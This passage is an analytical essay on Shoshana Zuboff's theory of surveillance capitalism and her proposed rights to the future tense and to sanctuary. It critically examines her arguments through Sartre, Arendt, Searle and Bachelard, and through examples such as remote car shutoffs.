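# Shoshana Zuboff on human autonomy, sanctuary and the "right to the future tense"

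## What Zuboff says is being taken from people

Shoshana Zuboff (born 1951) is an American social psychologist and a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. She is best known for the idea of surveillance capitalism, an economy in which companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions of what people will do, and sell the predictions. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2019) argues that these companies endanger two rights that nobody had needed to name before. The right to the future tense is roughly the right to author one's own future, and the right to sanctuary is the right to a refuge that outside power may not enter. Her claim that the companies endanger these rights depends on her account of what they collect, who pays them for it, and why they profit from interfering in people's lives as well as watching them. If that account is wrong,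 the rights may still be attractive, but it is no longer clear that anyone is violating them.

### From the paper mill to Google

Zuboff studied at Harvard with B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist, who wanted psychology to study observable behavior and leave out the inner life. Much of her later work reads as a long argument with him. In 1981, a young manager at a paper mill in a small southern town asked her whether everyone would end up working for a smart machine, or whether there would be smart people around the machine. She tried to answer him in her first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), for which she studied workers and managers at a handful of American companies as computers were introduced. Zuboff saw that a computer automates a task and also produces information about it, and she coined the verb "informate" for this second effect. Workers could learn from the information,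 but managers could use it to watch them. According to a critical sketch of her career in New Left Review, Zuboff was already imagining in 1988 that the computerized workplace might realize the behaviorist's ideal of a society controlled by surveillance and nudges.

Her next book, *The Support Economy* (2002), was much more optimistic. She and James Maxmin, a former chief executive, argued that businesses would find a great deal of unmet demand if they used the new technology to support each customer as an individual. But she told the Harvard Gazette in *High tech is watching you* (2019) that by 2007 she understood that a new variant of capitalism had taken hold instead.

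That earlier hope helps explain why Zuboff borrows so much of Marx's vocabulary in the 2019 book but does not call for an end to capitalism. She objects that one "rogue mutation" of capitalism no longer needs the public. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, an article from the same period, compares General Motors with Google. General Motors employed 735,000 people when its market value peaked in 1965, and it sold its cars to people much like its workers. Up to 2016, Google had never employed more than 75,000 people, and the people who use its search engine are not the ones who pay it.

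### How leftover data becomes something to sell

Every Google search left a record of what the user typed and did. In its early years, the company regarded these logs as waste and stored them carelessly. Then its engineers realized that they could use the logs to improve search results. Zuboff thinks nobody had much to complain of at this stage. Users supplied the data without meaning to, but they got all its value back as better search, and Google had nothing left over to sell.

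This changed in 2001, when the dot-com crash led investors to press Google for revenue. Until then, advertisers had chosen the search terms beside which their ads would appear. Google now used its logs, and its skill at analyzing them, to match ads to users. Zuboff calls the data that a company holds beyond what it needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus." Machine learning turns this surplus into what she calls a prediction product, a forecast of what people will do "now, soon, and later." Businesses that profit from knowing this bid for it in what she calls behavioral futures markets. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. In Zuboff's account, users are the source of the raw material, not the buyers, the sellers or the product.

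Her description fits an ad auction a little loosely. Advertisers pay for views or clicks rather than for the forecasts themselves, which help decide whose ad is shown. Her argument still holds, because payment by results gives the seller a reason to influence what people do. Suppose an advertiser pays a dollar for each click (the figures here are invented). A company that shows the ad to a thousand people, each with a 2 percent chance of clicking, can expect $20. It could expect $40 if better data helped it find a thousand people with a 4 percent chance, or if it raised the original group's chance to 4 percent, perhaps with a well-timed prompt. Once better sorting becomes hard to achieve, a firm with competitors has a strong reason to try changing people's behavior instead.

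Zuboff describes a series of competitive pressures on companies. At first they wanted more data because it improved their predictions. Then they wanted more varied data, so they began collecting it beyond the browser, in cars, kitchens and bedrooms, and recording more intimate details such as tone of voice or a clenched jaw. Finally, she says, they found that the surest way to predict behavior is to "intervene at its source and ..." In *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, an interview for the British innovation foundation Nesta, she says data scientists call this last step a shift from "monitoring" to "actuation."

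Zuboff usually describes the motive as a hunger for certainty, which is not quite right, because a company's customers want sales. If the company were certain that a man would never buy running shoes, that knowledge would be worth little more than the price of the ad it didn't need to show him. Zuboff comes closer when she quotes a research director at Gartner, a business advisory firm, on the coming of "guaranteed outcomes." She remarks that nobody can guarantee an outcome without the power to make it happen.

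Zuboff defines privacy as the right to decide whether to keep a thing secret or tell it, and to whom. She argues that companies that collect data without asking have largely taken over this right, since they now decide who learns what. She therefore finds it misleading to say, as people usually do, that what has been lost is privacy. Her 2019 book opens with the "Aware Home", a house full of sensors that engineers at Georgia Tech designed in 2000, in which all the information would stay on computers that the occupants wore and controlled. By 2018 the comparable device was Google's Nest thermostat, which uploads its data to the company's servers. Two University of London scholars worked out that a buyer who fully joined Nest's network of connected devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. Because the sensors are much alike in the two cases, Zuboff blames the business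 model and not the technology.

Zuboff says that collecting data takes decisions about knowledge away from people. Shaping behavior, she says, goes further and takes "direct aim at individual autonomy." The case for a right to the future tense depends entirely on that second charge.

### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Zuboff calls this shaping "behavior modification," meaning automated intervention that makes people's actions match what a company wants. She distinguishes three methods of it.

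Tuning works by cues and nudges, which a company delivers when they are most likely to work. One of Zuboff's examples is a BUY button for shoes that appears on a runner's phone just as endorphins rise at the end of a run. The runner can ignore it, and may well have wanted the shoes anyway.

Herding changes a person's surroundings, closing off alternatives until the wanted action is the easiest or only one left. For example, a lender or insurer might remotely shut down a car's engine when a payment is late, which stops the driver from driving without persuading her of anything. A software developer whom Zuboff interviewed was cheerful about the possibilities. *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, The Nation's review of the book, quotes him as saying "we can just shut your car down." He also described a television that turns itself off to make its owner sleep.

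In conditioning, Skinner's method, the experimenter rewards a chosen behavior on a schedule until the subject produces it reliably. Another engineer told Zuboff that his company records people's behavior, sorts it into good and bad, and develops "data pellets" that select the good behavior. The phrase recalls the food pellets that Skinner's laboratory animals earned by pressing a lever.

The boundaries between Zuboff's categories are not sharp. Her favorite example of herding is Pokémon Go, the augmented-reality game from Niantic Labs, a company that began inside Google. Restaurants and shops paid to have the game bring players to their doors, but players could still walk past. A reward drew them in, which looks more like conditioning than like disabling a car so that it will not start. The difference matters morally, because an offer that a person could refuse and a machine that leaves her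 no choice do not obviously wrong her in the same way. Zuboff also says that these methods work by getting around people's awareness, but secrecy is not common to all the cases, since a driver whose car will not start knows that something has been done to her.

Much of Zuboff's evidence in this part of the argument is testimony from people who build or buy the systems. The chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain told her that "you can make people do things with this technology," and that moving even five percent of them counts. Five percent of a drugstore chain's customers is many people, and influencing them is worth paying for, but the other ninety-five percent do what they would have done anyway. Such testimony is good evidence of what companies are trying to do, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because it comes from people with a professional interest in success. Zuboff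 concedes that advertisers have always used suggestion and social comparison. She thinks the new element is a network of cheap sensors that lets companies watch and prompt people continuously, automatically and individually, with "unprecedented accuracy, intimacy, and effectiveness." It is easy to accept that the watching and prompting are continuous and automatic, but how effective they are is an empirical question that her interviews can't settle.

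### Instrumentarian power and Big Other

A company that could do all this reliably would have a kind of power over people that Zuboff thinks the old names for power do not fit. She calls it instrumentarian power. It works by monitoring and steering behavior, without violence and regardless of what anyone believes. It relies on what she calls Big Other, the connected devices and software through which companies record and influence what people do. She chose the name to correct George Orwell's Big Brother, writing that "there is no brother here of any kind." The "Other" comes from behaviorism, which looks at a person from outside, as an organism among organisms.

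Critics had often called Google and Facebook totalitarian. Zuboff rejects the word and says that their power is in many ways the "precise opposite" of totalitarian power. Totalitarian rulers governed by terror, but they also wanted each person's inner loyalty. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party isn't finished with Winston Smith until he loves Big Brother. Users of a company that sells predictions, by contrast, may despise it and hold any politics or religion they like, as long as they keep acting in ways it can record and steer. Zuboff calls the company's attitude "radical indifference." The company may still study people's feelings closely, but only because grief or anger may predict a purchase.

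Zuboff has a practical reason for distinguishing instrumentarian power from totalitarianism. She thinks the wrong name hinders resistance, presumably because people watching for secret police and an official creed will see neither and conclude that nothing is wrong. But the two are less distinct than she suggests. She describes totalitarianism as a political project and instrumentarian power as a market one, yet she also says that Cambridge Analytica, the data firm at the center of a 2018 scandal over political targeting, took over methods that were already standard in the industry, which means that commercial tools can serve political ends. Zuboff's (2026) opinion piece in El País, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, also ran under a longer headline that ends with "Big Tech's totalitarians-for-profit." Editors often write headlines, but this one is hard to reconcile with her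 2019 position, even if "for-profit" preserves the commercial motive.

### The place of the two rights, and the work since 2019

Most of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* is description, and in the chapters on rights Zuboff responds to what she has just described. Chapter 9, "Rendition from the Depths," is about companies' efforts to extract data on personality and emotion. It ends with what Zuboff, following the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, calls the will to will, the inner act by which a person commits to being the author of her choices. Chapter 10, "Make Them Dance," covers methods of behavior modification, and chapter 11, "The Right to the Future Tense," closes the book's second part. The third part covers instrumentarian power and life under it, and ends with chapter 17, "The Right to Sanctuary."

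Since then Zuboff has written less about the self and more about knowledge and democracy. She asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) treats Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, with the businesses around them, as a single institutional order locked in a "death match" with democracy. Her view of Apple had hardened since 2019, when she described it as still in conflict with itself over these practices. A book with nearly the same title came out in Russian in 2025. In it, according to Pobedonostsev's (2025) review, *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff argues that people are losing their "epistemic rights" and that governments should end the covert collection of personal data, on which the whole business depends.

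Her next book in English is late. In December 2025 she hoped to publish it in 2026, and the British bookseller Blackwell's at one time listed an untitled hardback for 24 September of that year. Her UK publisher, Profile Books, had scheduled it for 18 March 2027, but that date seems to have lapsed too. Akademibokhandeln in Sweden and Lehmanns in Switzerland both list it for 6 May 2027, a date Lehmanns attributes to the publisher, but a later version of the publisher's page gives no date. The book still has no title. At 224 pages, it would be less than a third the length of its predecessor. The blurb repeats the "death match" and much of the opening of the 2022 paper, so the book will probably be more about democracy and its institutions than about the will.

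## The will to will and the right to the future tense

Chapter 11 of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* begins with Zuboff at her desk in the early morning. Books and papers cover most of the floor, and she senses that visiting friends pity her for the way the work limits her life. But she has "never felt more free," she writes, because she promised to finish this book and is keeping the promise. From this example she builds her case for a right to the future tense, in roughly six steps:

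1. A person who makes a promise commits herself to a future that will not come about unless she wills it.
2. The will is the faculty that lets her do this. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called it the "organ for the future," as memory is the organ for the past.
3. Promising presupposes freedom, which the philosopher John Searle locates in a gap between having reasons to act and acting.
4. A claim on one's own future is therefore a condition of a fully human life.
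5. People turn such a claim into a formal right only when something threatens it. Nobody has declared a right to breathe.
6. Companies that modify behavior for profit now threaten this claim.

Blue Labyrinths' *Intimations of Dystopia*, an essay on Zuboff's book, suggests that the tone of her prose conveys the loss of human agency without theory. That may be enough for a warning, but a right imposes obligations on other people, who can fairly ask for the argument behind it.

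Zuboff's first step, "To make a promise is to predict the future," is slightly wrong, because someone can predict that she will be late without promising anything. Breaking a promise lets somebody down, whereas a failed prediction is only a mistake. The example of the book hardly depends on this difference, so it illustrates resolve better than promising. Zuboff says that her publisher would survive if she gave up and that her readers would find other books, and a novelist who had told nobody about her novel could finish it by the same daily effort.

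### Whether anyone can take the will away

Zuboff relies on two remarks by Sartre for the will to will, that "freedom is nothing but the existence of our will" and that willing is not enough, since one must also will to will. But the first remark continues "or of our passions," because Sartre was arguing that the will is no freer than the passions. He thought that a person who faints in danger acts as freely as one who calmly looks for a way out. Most people would say that fainting just happens to a person, but Sartre saw it as a response to the danger with its own purpose, like the calm search. To will to will is to choose to respond deliberately instead of emotionally, and he did not think that this prior choice was itself an act of will. This makes him an awkward ally for Zuboff, since on his view the runner who buys shoes in a rush of endorphins chooses as freely as one who has compared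 prices for a week.

Sartre also had less faith in resolutions than Zuboff has. She calls her promise an "anchor" against moods and temptations. In the introduction to her translation of Sartre's *L'Être et le Néant*, Hazel Barnes explains that for him nothing in a person's past or personality ensures that she will go on behaving as she usually does. Sartre gives the example of a gambler who has sincerely decided to stop and finds, at the table, that yesterday's decision has no force unless he makes it again. Zuboff's routine of sitting down each morning to write fits this view rather well, but her idea of a promise as an anchor doesn't.

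A more serious difficulty is that Sartre's kind of freedom may be impossible to threaten. In the same work, titled *Being and Nothingness* in English, he calls it "absurd to suppose" that the state of technology restricts human possibilities. For him, to be free is to choose oneself in whatever world one is born into. He was discussing people who lacked cars or artillery, not people whom others controlled, but he said much the same of a slave in chains. If he was right, Google can't endanger anyone's freedom, and the last step of the argument fails. Zuboff partly agrees, writing that her inward freedom to create meaning remains "no matter how much is taken from me."

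Zuboff can avoid this problem by distinguishing the power to will from its effect. A company may leave a woman fully able to make a decision and still arrange her circumstances so that the decision has little effect on what she does. Zuboff seems to have this in mind when she says that companies usurp the right rather than extinguish it. The distinction strengthens her argument, although Sartre no longer contributes much to it.

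Martin Heidegger, whose work influenced Sartre and Arendt, used "will to will" to criticize the spirit of the technological age, in which people pursue control for the sake of more control. In that sense, the phrase describes the companies Zuboff criticizes better than it describes a writer at her desk.

### Promises to oneself and promises to others

Arendt matters more to the argument. Zuboff had already invoked her in a 1988 book on computers at work, as Lucas notes in *The Surveillance Business*. In chapter 11, Zuboff takes the "organ for the future" from *Willing*, the second volume of Arendt's *The Life of the Mind*, and the description of promises as "islands of predictability" from *The Human Condition* (1958).

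In *The Human Condition*, Arendt treats promising as something people do with one another and says that nobody can feel bound by a promise made only to himself. In her essay "What Is Freedom?", she denies that political freedom belongs to the will. She argues that people are free only while they are acting, and that they need others to act with. She takes the will seriously in *Willing*, but even that volume ends in dissatisfaction. Zerilli, in *From Willing to Judging*, points out that Arendt closed it by announcing a further volume on judgment, as a response to the impasses she had found in "every philosophy of the will." Samantha Hill, in an essay that (Roughly) Daily quotes, describes willing as a state of inner conflict that comes before action, while the picture of the will as a steady compass is Zuboff's own.

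Zuboff comes closer to Arendt in the second part of the chapter, "We Will to Will," where she describes how people who join their promises can act together toward a shared future. If she had started from this idea, the main harm in her account would have been to what people can do together, such as strike, marry or found a town. That would suit her later writing on democracy, but it would give less support to a right that each person holds alone as the author of her life. Arendt also warned that promises lose their power when people try to use them to secure the whole of the future. Zuboff could have used this warning to argue against a market in guaranteed outcomes.

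### Who would owe what to whom

Writing a book illustrates Searle's gap. A person can have excellent reasons to write one and still have to decide to do it, begin, and keep going for years. Searle leaves open whether the gap is real, and in the passage Zuboff quotes he says that "even if the gap is an illusion it is one we cannot shake off." He shows that people who make promises must think of themselves as free. Zuboff goes further when she calls her experience of freedom "an inviolate truth." Searle's weaker claim is probably enough for her purpose, since courts enforce promises without settling whether anyone has free will.

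His account of rights asks more of her. "A right is always a right against somebody," he says in remarks reprinted in The Dish's *Are There Really Universal Rights?* (2014). The human rights chapter of his *Making the Social World* also appeared in Spanish, and there Searle (2013), in *Derechos humanos*, gives the basic form:

If X has a right to do A, then Y has an obligation not to interfere with X's doing A.

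He adds that nobody should speak of a human right without being ready to say whom it is against, exactly what those people must do or not do, and why.

Zuboff asserts the right to the future tense against surveillance capitalists. But a right that people have simply as human beings normally holds against everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child's right against abuse, which puts a duty on every other person. A right to the future tense would then bind governments, employers and spouses as well as Google. Zuboff's own history supports this wider version. She recounts how a Senate subcommittee under Sam Ervin condemned behavior modification in 1974, when hardly anyone could imagine such methods belonging to anyone but the government. A right against the state alone would not have covered the companies that came later.

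It is harder to say what everyone must refrain from doing. A duty not to interfere would be far too broad, because a rival who gets the job I wanted interferes with the future I imagined, and so does a woman who turns down my marriage proposal. A duty to help people reach the futures they want would correspond to a positive right, and Searle distrusts most positive rights because their advocates seldom say who must pay for them. The duty has to concern the means people use. One version would forbid steering another person's conduct for one's own ends by bypassing her judgment or by removing her options without her agreement. This is more modest than Zuboff's talk of authorship, but people could obey it.

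Searle thinks people create rights, as they create money, and that rights work only while people recognize them, although in one sense a person keeps a right that others refuse to recognize. Zuboff can therefore consistently call the right to the future tense "elemental" and say that it needs declaring now. But a threat to the right explains only why it needs declaring now, not why anyone has a duty to respect it. Better records also threaten people's ability to lie about their age, and nobody infers a right to do so. Her case for the duty depends on her claim that a fully human life requires some authorship of one's future. She supports this claim mainly with her own experience, though few readers are likely to deny it outright.

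Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, accepts that personalized advertising is more persuasive than older advertising, but she wants a more technical analysis before she will believe that it endangers the right to the future tense. She also complains that Zuboff's language turns figurative when the reader most needs to know what the technology does.

### The uncontract and the Kippings' Buick

Zuboff's most concrete example is a car that a lender shuts down remotely after a missed payment. She quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying that this is now "a lot easier" for the lender. Varian calls this a new form of contract, but Zuboff calls it an "uncontract," an arrangement that machines monitor and enforce automatically, in place of promises that people can renegotiate.

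In the lecture *Computer Mediated Transactions*, Varian (2010) starts from the simplest contract, "I will do X if you do Y," which works only if each party can check on the other. Suppose a rental company would charge less to customers who kept to the speed limit. It can make that offer only if it can measure their speed, which a transmitter in the trunk makes possible. Everyone then gains except, as he admits in a footnote, the customers who like to speed. Devices that shut off a car after missed payments were already on sale, and he cites a 2006 newspaper report about high-risk buyers. He traces such checking back to around 3300 BC, when Mediterranean merchants sealed clay tokens in an envelope, one for each barrel on the ship, so that the receiver could break it open and count. The cash register, invented in 1883 by a saloon owner whose staff were stealing, may have made shopkeepers more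 willing to hire people from outside the family.

Monitoring can let strangers make deals they otherwise would not. For example, a dealer who can stop a car remotely may sell one to a buyer with bad credit. People have been checking whether others kept their promises for most of the "several millennia of societal evolution" that Zuboff says the uncontract "disposes of."

Zuboff's better argument draws on the economist Oliver Williamson. Every complex contract is incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, and when something unexpected happens they have to work out together what to do. She compares them to builders, who always meet problems that the blueprint left out. A shutoff device detects only that the money did not arrive, so it cannot take account of the reason.

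To show what would be lost, she tells the story of Pat and Stanford Kipping of Belleville, Illinois. In 2016 they owed their credit union $350 on a 1998 Buick and could not make the $95 monthly payment because of the cost of their medicine. Jim Ford, the repossession agent, waived his fee, stayed for tea, and offered to pay the debt himself. The manager insisted on the "process" but eventually agreed to "work with" the couple. Within a day, an online appeal raised enough to pay off the car and buy them a Thanksgiving turkey, with $1,000 left over as a gift. Zuboff says nobody would have listened to them if the car had been shut off remotely.

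News reports give a somewhat different account. The Kippings, aged 82 and 70 according to CURepossession's *Repo man repos elderly couple's car, then pays it off* (2016), lived in Red Bud. It was Ford's firm that was in Belleville, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hide Your Kicks, Hide Your Wife*. More importantly, the $350 was only the amount past due. According to Neatorama's *Repo Man Took Car, Paid It Off, Returned It* (2016), Ford tried to arrange a deal with the bank, failed, and took the car. He then raised more than $3,500 in one night and paid the bank the full $2,501 owed.

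In this version, the lender enforced the contract and was repaid in full. The kindness came from Ford, who was not a party to the loan, and from people who had never met the couple. Ethics Alarms (2016) treats the episode as a story about one man's conscience, which seems right. The episode is a fine example of charity but shows very little about contracts as shared problem-solving.

Zuboff could reply that Ford had the chance to be charitable because somebody had to go to the Kippings' door. Slow enforcement also gave the Kippings time, an advantage she does not mention. At $95 a month, $350 is nearly four payments, so they had been driving the Buick for months while they were behind. A shutoff could have ended that at the first missed payment.

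But not everyone who enforces debts in person is as merciful as Ford. The National Consumer Law Center's *Repo Madness* (2022) begins with a 17-year-old in Massachusetts who went out in 2007 with his 20-year-old brother and four teenage boys to repossess the car of a woman who had just emerged from bankruptcy. Ford told a reporter in WSVN's *Illinois repo man pays off elderly couple's car after he tows it* that debtors had shot at him and run him over. A remote shutoff removes both the danger of these encounters and the chance for mercy.

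A legal rule would protect debtors more reliably than the hope of a kind agent. *Repo Madness* (Plunkett, Stanley and colleagues, 2010) describes self-help repossession, in which the creditor or its agent simply takes the car, provided that the creditor has a valid security interest in it. Wisconsin took this power away from lenders in the 1970s, and Whitford and Laufer (1975) studied the results in *The Impact of Denying Self-Help Repossession of Automobiles*. A similar law could allow the device but require a hearing before anyone switched off a car. That would give debtors a chance to explain themselves, including those whose stories no newspaper picks up. Zuboff's complaint is much stronger against enforcement that only one side controls than against automation in general.

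### Predicting, deciding and intervening

A company does not seem to take people's future from them just by predicting what they will do, although Zuboff often writes as if it did. Suppose a friend is sure that Anna will turn down a job in another city, and he is right. His prediction has done nothing to her future. If he told her about it, she could even take the job to spite him. A company that only made the same forecast would not violate her right to the future tense, although it might have violated her privacy to make it.

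If a lender refuses Anna a loan because of her credit score, the score doesn't change her conduct, but she can't buy the car. A loan rests on a promise to repay, and the lender is rejecting hers because of how people with similar records have behaved. Of all decisions based on prediction, this comes closest to violating the right to the future tense. But nobody has a general duty to accept other people's promises. Anna may object that the score is wrong, discriminatory or secret. These are serious complaints, but they call for other rights. Market Design quotes reporting that carmakers gather data on people's driving for insurers, sometimes without the drivers' knowledge. This secrecy also calls for other rights, because it is wrong even if the insurers' forecasts are perfect.

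Suppose a man has promised his wife to stop gambling. A betting company predicts that his resolve will be weakest on Friday night, after he gets paid, and sends him a free bet then. The company is using its forecast to bring about what it forecast, for its own profit and against his promise. He can still refuse, but the right seems meant for cases like this.

The same man might install software that blocks every betting site for a year. The block removes his options more thoroughly than any free bet and makes the outcome nearly certain, yet he is exercising his right to the future tense as plainly as Zuboff does when she sits down to write. So neither certainty nor the loss of options is wrong in itself. Whether a restriction is wrong depends on whose purpose it serves and whether the person chose it knowing what it would do. The shutoff device in a car loan falls in between, because the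 buyer signed the contract, but the dealer wrote it and the buyer may have had no other way to get a car.

Consent cannot be the only test. Varian mentions that many states require drunk-driving offenders to use an ignition lock that tests their breath. In 1974 the Ervin subcommittee was alarmed by wearable, computer-controlled devices meant to "prevent a suspected behavior from occurring," and the ignition lock is not very different. If the lock seems acceptable, it is presumably because the state imposes it openly, after an offense, to protect other people on the road.

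These cases also help with a puzzle that Hafermalz raises. She learned on Twitter that she could review Zuboff's book, searched for it on Google and bought it for her Kindle. She asks whether she chose to review it or the companies modified her behavior, and how anyone could tell "original" behavior from "modified". Often nobody can, but we can still judge whether a company acted wrongly. The betting company treats the man badly even if he would have gambled that night anyway, just as someone who bribes a juror does wrong even if the juror had already made up his mind.

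### Predictable people and free people

Zuboff writes that "there is no freedom without uncertainty." One objection is that promises exist to reduce uncertainty. A woman who keeps her word is easier to predict, and if predictability made people less free, she would lose some freedom with every promise she kept.

Zuboff can answer that the source of the predictability matters. The woman is predictable because of what she has decided, and the person she promised can release her. This is a good answer, but it means giving up the slogan about uncertainty, since her freedom now lies in having made the decision herself. Arendt makes a similar point in a sentence Zuboff quotes, saying that the future stays uncertain "no matter how high a degree of probability prediction may attain." The person still has to decide, however good the forecast, so better forecasting cannot threaten the will unless somebody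 acts on the forecast.

Another objection comes from compatibilists, philosophers who think people can be free even if everything they do has prior causes and a sufficiently well-informed observer could foresee it. Someone might be certain that an honest woman will return a lost wallet, but that is no reason to think her unfree. If compatibilists are right, a flawless prediction product would leave everyone as free as before. Zuboff relies on her "direct experience of freedom," but this can't settle the question, because a completely predictable person could have the same experience.

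Zuboff would do better to accept the point. Compatibilists still care which causes move a person. The woman who returns the wallet because she thinks she should is acting freely in a way she would not be if somebody were steering her by exploiting a tiredness she hadn't noticed. The right to the future tense depends only on this difference, so Zuboff can defend it without Searle's gap.

The difference is not always clear, since everyone's desires come partly from parents, friends and advertisements. Zuboff's former teacher Skinner concluded that the environment controls people anyway and that the only sensible question is how to design it well. Even if she granted him this, she could insist that the designers should answer to the people whose lives they are designing. That objection to unaccountable power would not require her to win the argument about free will first.

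## The right to sanctuary and the laws Zuboff asks for

A right to make one's own decisions is worth little to someone who has never had the chance to work out what she wants. In chapter 17 of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff argues that people need a refuge where they can do this. She begins with the summer night when lightning burned down her family's house. Afterward she remembered the house less as rooms than as light and smells, such as her mother's scent in a drawer of scarves. Her grief began to ease only when she read the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, from whom she takes the idea that a self forms in a sheltered place. She also draws on psychology and the history of asylum, and concludes that everyone has a right to sanctuary, inward as well as physical.

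### Houses, temples and castles

In *The Poetics of Space*, Bachelard examines how people's inner lives take shape in the places where they have lived. He calls the house "the human being's first world" and discusses its corners, drawers and locks, as well as nests and shells as images of the same need for cover. Zuboff thinks home is where people first learn to tell inside from outside, private from public, and self from other. She argues that these distinctions weaken once a toothbrush sends data to a distant company.

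Bachelard was interpreting happy memories, not comparing children who had a quiet corner with children who had none, and many people who grew up in one crowded room have developed a definite sense of who they are. Zuboff allows for this when she writes in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a reprint of the book's opening pages, that home "need not always correspond to a single dwelling or place." This is sensible, but it means that the nearly foot-thick walls of her rebuilt house matter less than she suggests. Bachelard helps explain why an intrusion at home feels worse than one at an airport, but he gives little reason to think that a self cannot form without the kind of house he describes.

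The history of asylum has more to do with power than with selfhood. The Greeks consecrated sanctuaries where fugitives could be safe, and their word *asylon* means "unplunderable." In many parts of Europe, churches and monasteries kept the right of asylum into the eighteenth century. Zuboff says it faded because the rule of law took over its function. She sees its successor in English common law, which treated the home as a castle, free from arbitrary intrusion.

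A fugitive at an altar was visible to anyone in the temple, and his pursuers might know exactly where he was. He was safe because they accepted that they must not touch him. This history offers an idea that Bachelard can't, that the powerful should stop at certain boundaries whatever they might gain by crossing them. It does not show that people need to be unobserved. Zuboff needs the idea of such boundaries because people don't notice much of the data collection she objects to. A woman who has forgotten the sensor in her thermostat can still daydream in the peace that Bachelard valued. If the company wrongs her, it does so by intruding on her home and taking something from it, when the home should have been "unplunderable".

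### What people use privacy for

Zuboff cites a study by the psychologist Darhl Pedersen, "Psychological Functions of Privacy," as evidence that people need refuge. Pedersen treats privacy as a process by which people control a boundary, sometimes seeking company and sometimes restricting it. He distinguishes six kinds: solitude, isolation, anonymity, reserve, intimacy with friends and intimacy with family. Zuboff lists nine functions they serve: contemplation, autonomy, rejuvenation, confiding, freedom, creativity, recovery, catharsis and concealment. She adds that people cannot flourish or contribute usefully to society without such experiences.

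That last claim goes well beyond a list of functions. Zuboff calls the study empirical, but she doesn't say whom Pedersen studied or what he measured, and her summary doesn't describe anyone losing privacy. We can know what people use a thing for without knowing what happens when they lose it. Many people use a drink to relax after work, for example, and most of them could relax without one. To show harm, a researcher would have to follow people who lost some kind of privacy, compare them with similar people who kept it, and check whether those who lost it had found a substitute. Pedersen's categories are still useful. Two of his six kinds of privacy involve other people, and a third, anonymity, is easiest to find in a crowd, so a sanctuary could be a conversation or a city street as well as a locked room.

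Zuboff uses the study to answer people who ask what anyone has to hide. "If you've got nothing to hide, you are nothing," she writes. Taken literally, this is false, since a woman who tells her friends everything is still somebody. The line blurs the difference between having secrets and being able to keep them. The woman chooses each time to talk, and she would lose something if she lost that choice, even if she never wanted to keep quiet.

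Zuboff also describes "I have nothing to hide" as an excuse that works like a defense mechanism and helps people accept tracking they feel unable to escape. That is probably true of some people who say it. Others have thought about what a shoe company learns from their morning run and don't mind. But they can speak only for themselves. Someone who puts a listening device in the kitchen also exposes her children and guests, who haven't agreed to it and may have things to hide.

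### No exit

Chapter 16 is about young people on social media, and its last part takes its title from Sartre's play *No Exit*, in which three dead people share a room in hell and one of them, Garcin, concludes that "Hell is other people." Zuboff takes this to mean that nobody can find a balance between self and others while the others are constantly watching. She borrows the idea of a "backstage," where people drop the performance they keep up in company, from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A student told Zuboff that the backstage is shrinking for her generation. Even when she is walking alone, the student said, an ad appears on her phone or someone takes a photo, and she realizes she is onstage.

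The plot of Sartre's *No Exit* suits Zuboff's argument better than its title does, because the door opens near the end of the play and Garcin stays. He cannot bear to leave while one of the others thinks him a coward. A teenager can also put down her phone, and Zuboff explains why she doesn't by citing the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan, who wrote long before Facebook that adolescents have no self apart from "other people liking." A girl at this stage looks to her friends' reactions for proof that she exists. Zuboff argues that Facebook built its product around this need. The company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the "Like" button more than once but accepted it when data showed that it increased the number of comments.

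She supports this with a study in which a thousand students in ten countries tried to give up all digital media for 24 hours. In every country, a majority admitted they could not last the day. Many described panic or emptiness. This is good evidence of dependence, but the students also said they couldn't find their way around or arrange to meet anyone, so some of their distress came from the practical trouble of losing a map and a telephone. Zuboff also cites a three-year study, published in 2017, of more than five thousand Facebook users. A rise of one standard deviation in likes clicked, links clicked or status updates was associated with a fall of 5 to 8 percent of a standard deviation in self-reported mental health. That is a small change, about one point on a hypothetical questionnaire with a standard deviation of 15 points. And the researchers measured how much people used Facebook,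 not how closely they were being watched.

In the student's two examples, the person with the camera may judge her, but the company behind the ad, on Zuboff's own account, is indifferent to what she is like. Most of the suffering in chapter 16 comes from other young people, and some of it would continue on a social network without advertising. Zuboff's complaint against the companies must therefore be that they worsen the pressure young people put on one another because they profit from it. The story of the "Like" button supports that complaint, but it doesn't show that a thermostat has the same effect.

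### Whether promises need a refuge

Zuboff briefly connects her two rights near the end of chapter 17. She writes that people draw the capacities "to promise and to love" from an inwardness "born in sanctuary." If so, a company that destroys sanctuary also weakens the right to the future tense, even if it never steers anyone's behavior.

There is a plausible argument for this. A girl who becomes whatever her present audience wants cannot bind herself, because tomorrow's audience may want something else. To make a promise and mean it, she needs some convictions that stay the same whoever she is with, and she will probably form some of them alone. But the psychologists Zuboff cites in chapter 16 emphasize other people at least as much as solitude. Kegan thinks that adolescents grow up by meeting people who refuse to act as their mirrors, and in the research Zuboff summarizes, conflict, crisis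 and failure also play a part. Children learn about promises mostly by making them, as when a girl promises her brother a turn on the bicycle and he complains when she forgets.

So solitude may help people learn to promise, but it is not enough. The argument also fits young people better than adults. A prisoner under constant watch can still promise to write to his daughter and keep his word. If adults also have a right to sanctuary, as Zuboff clearly believes, that right can't rest only on how sanctuary helps people promise. The idea of a boundary that power must respect is a better basis because it applies at any age.

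### People who are not safe at home

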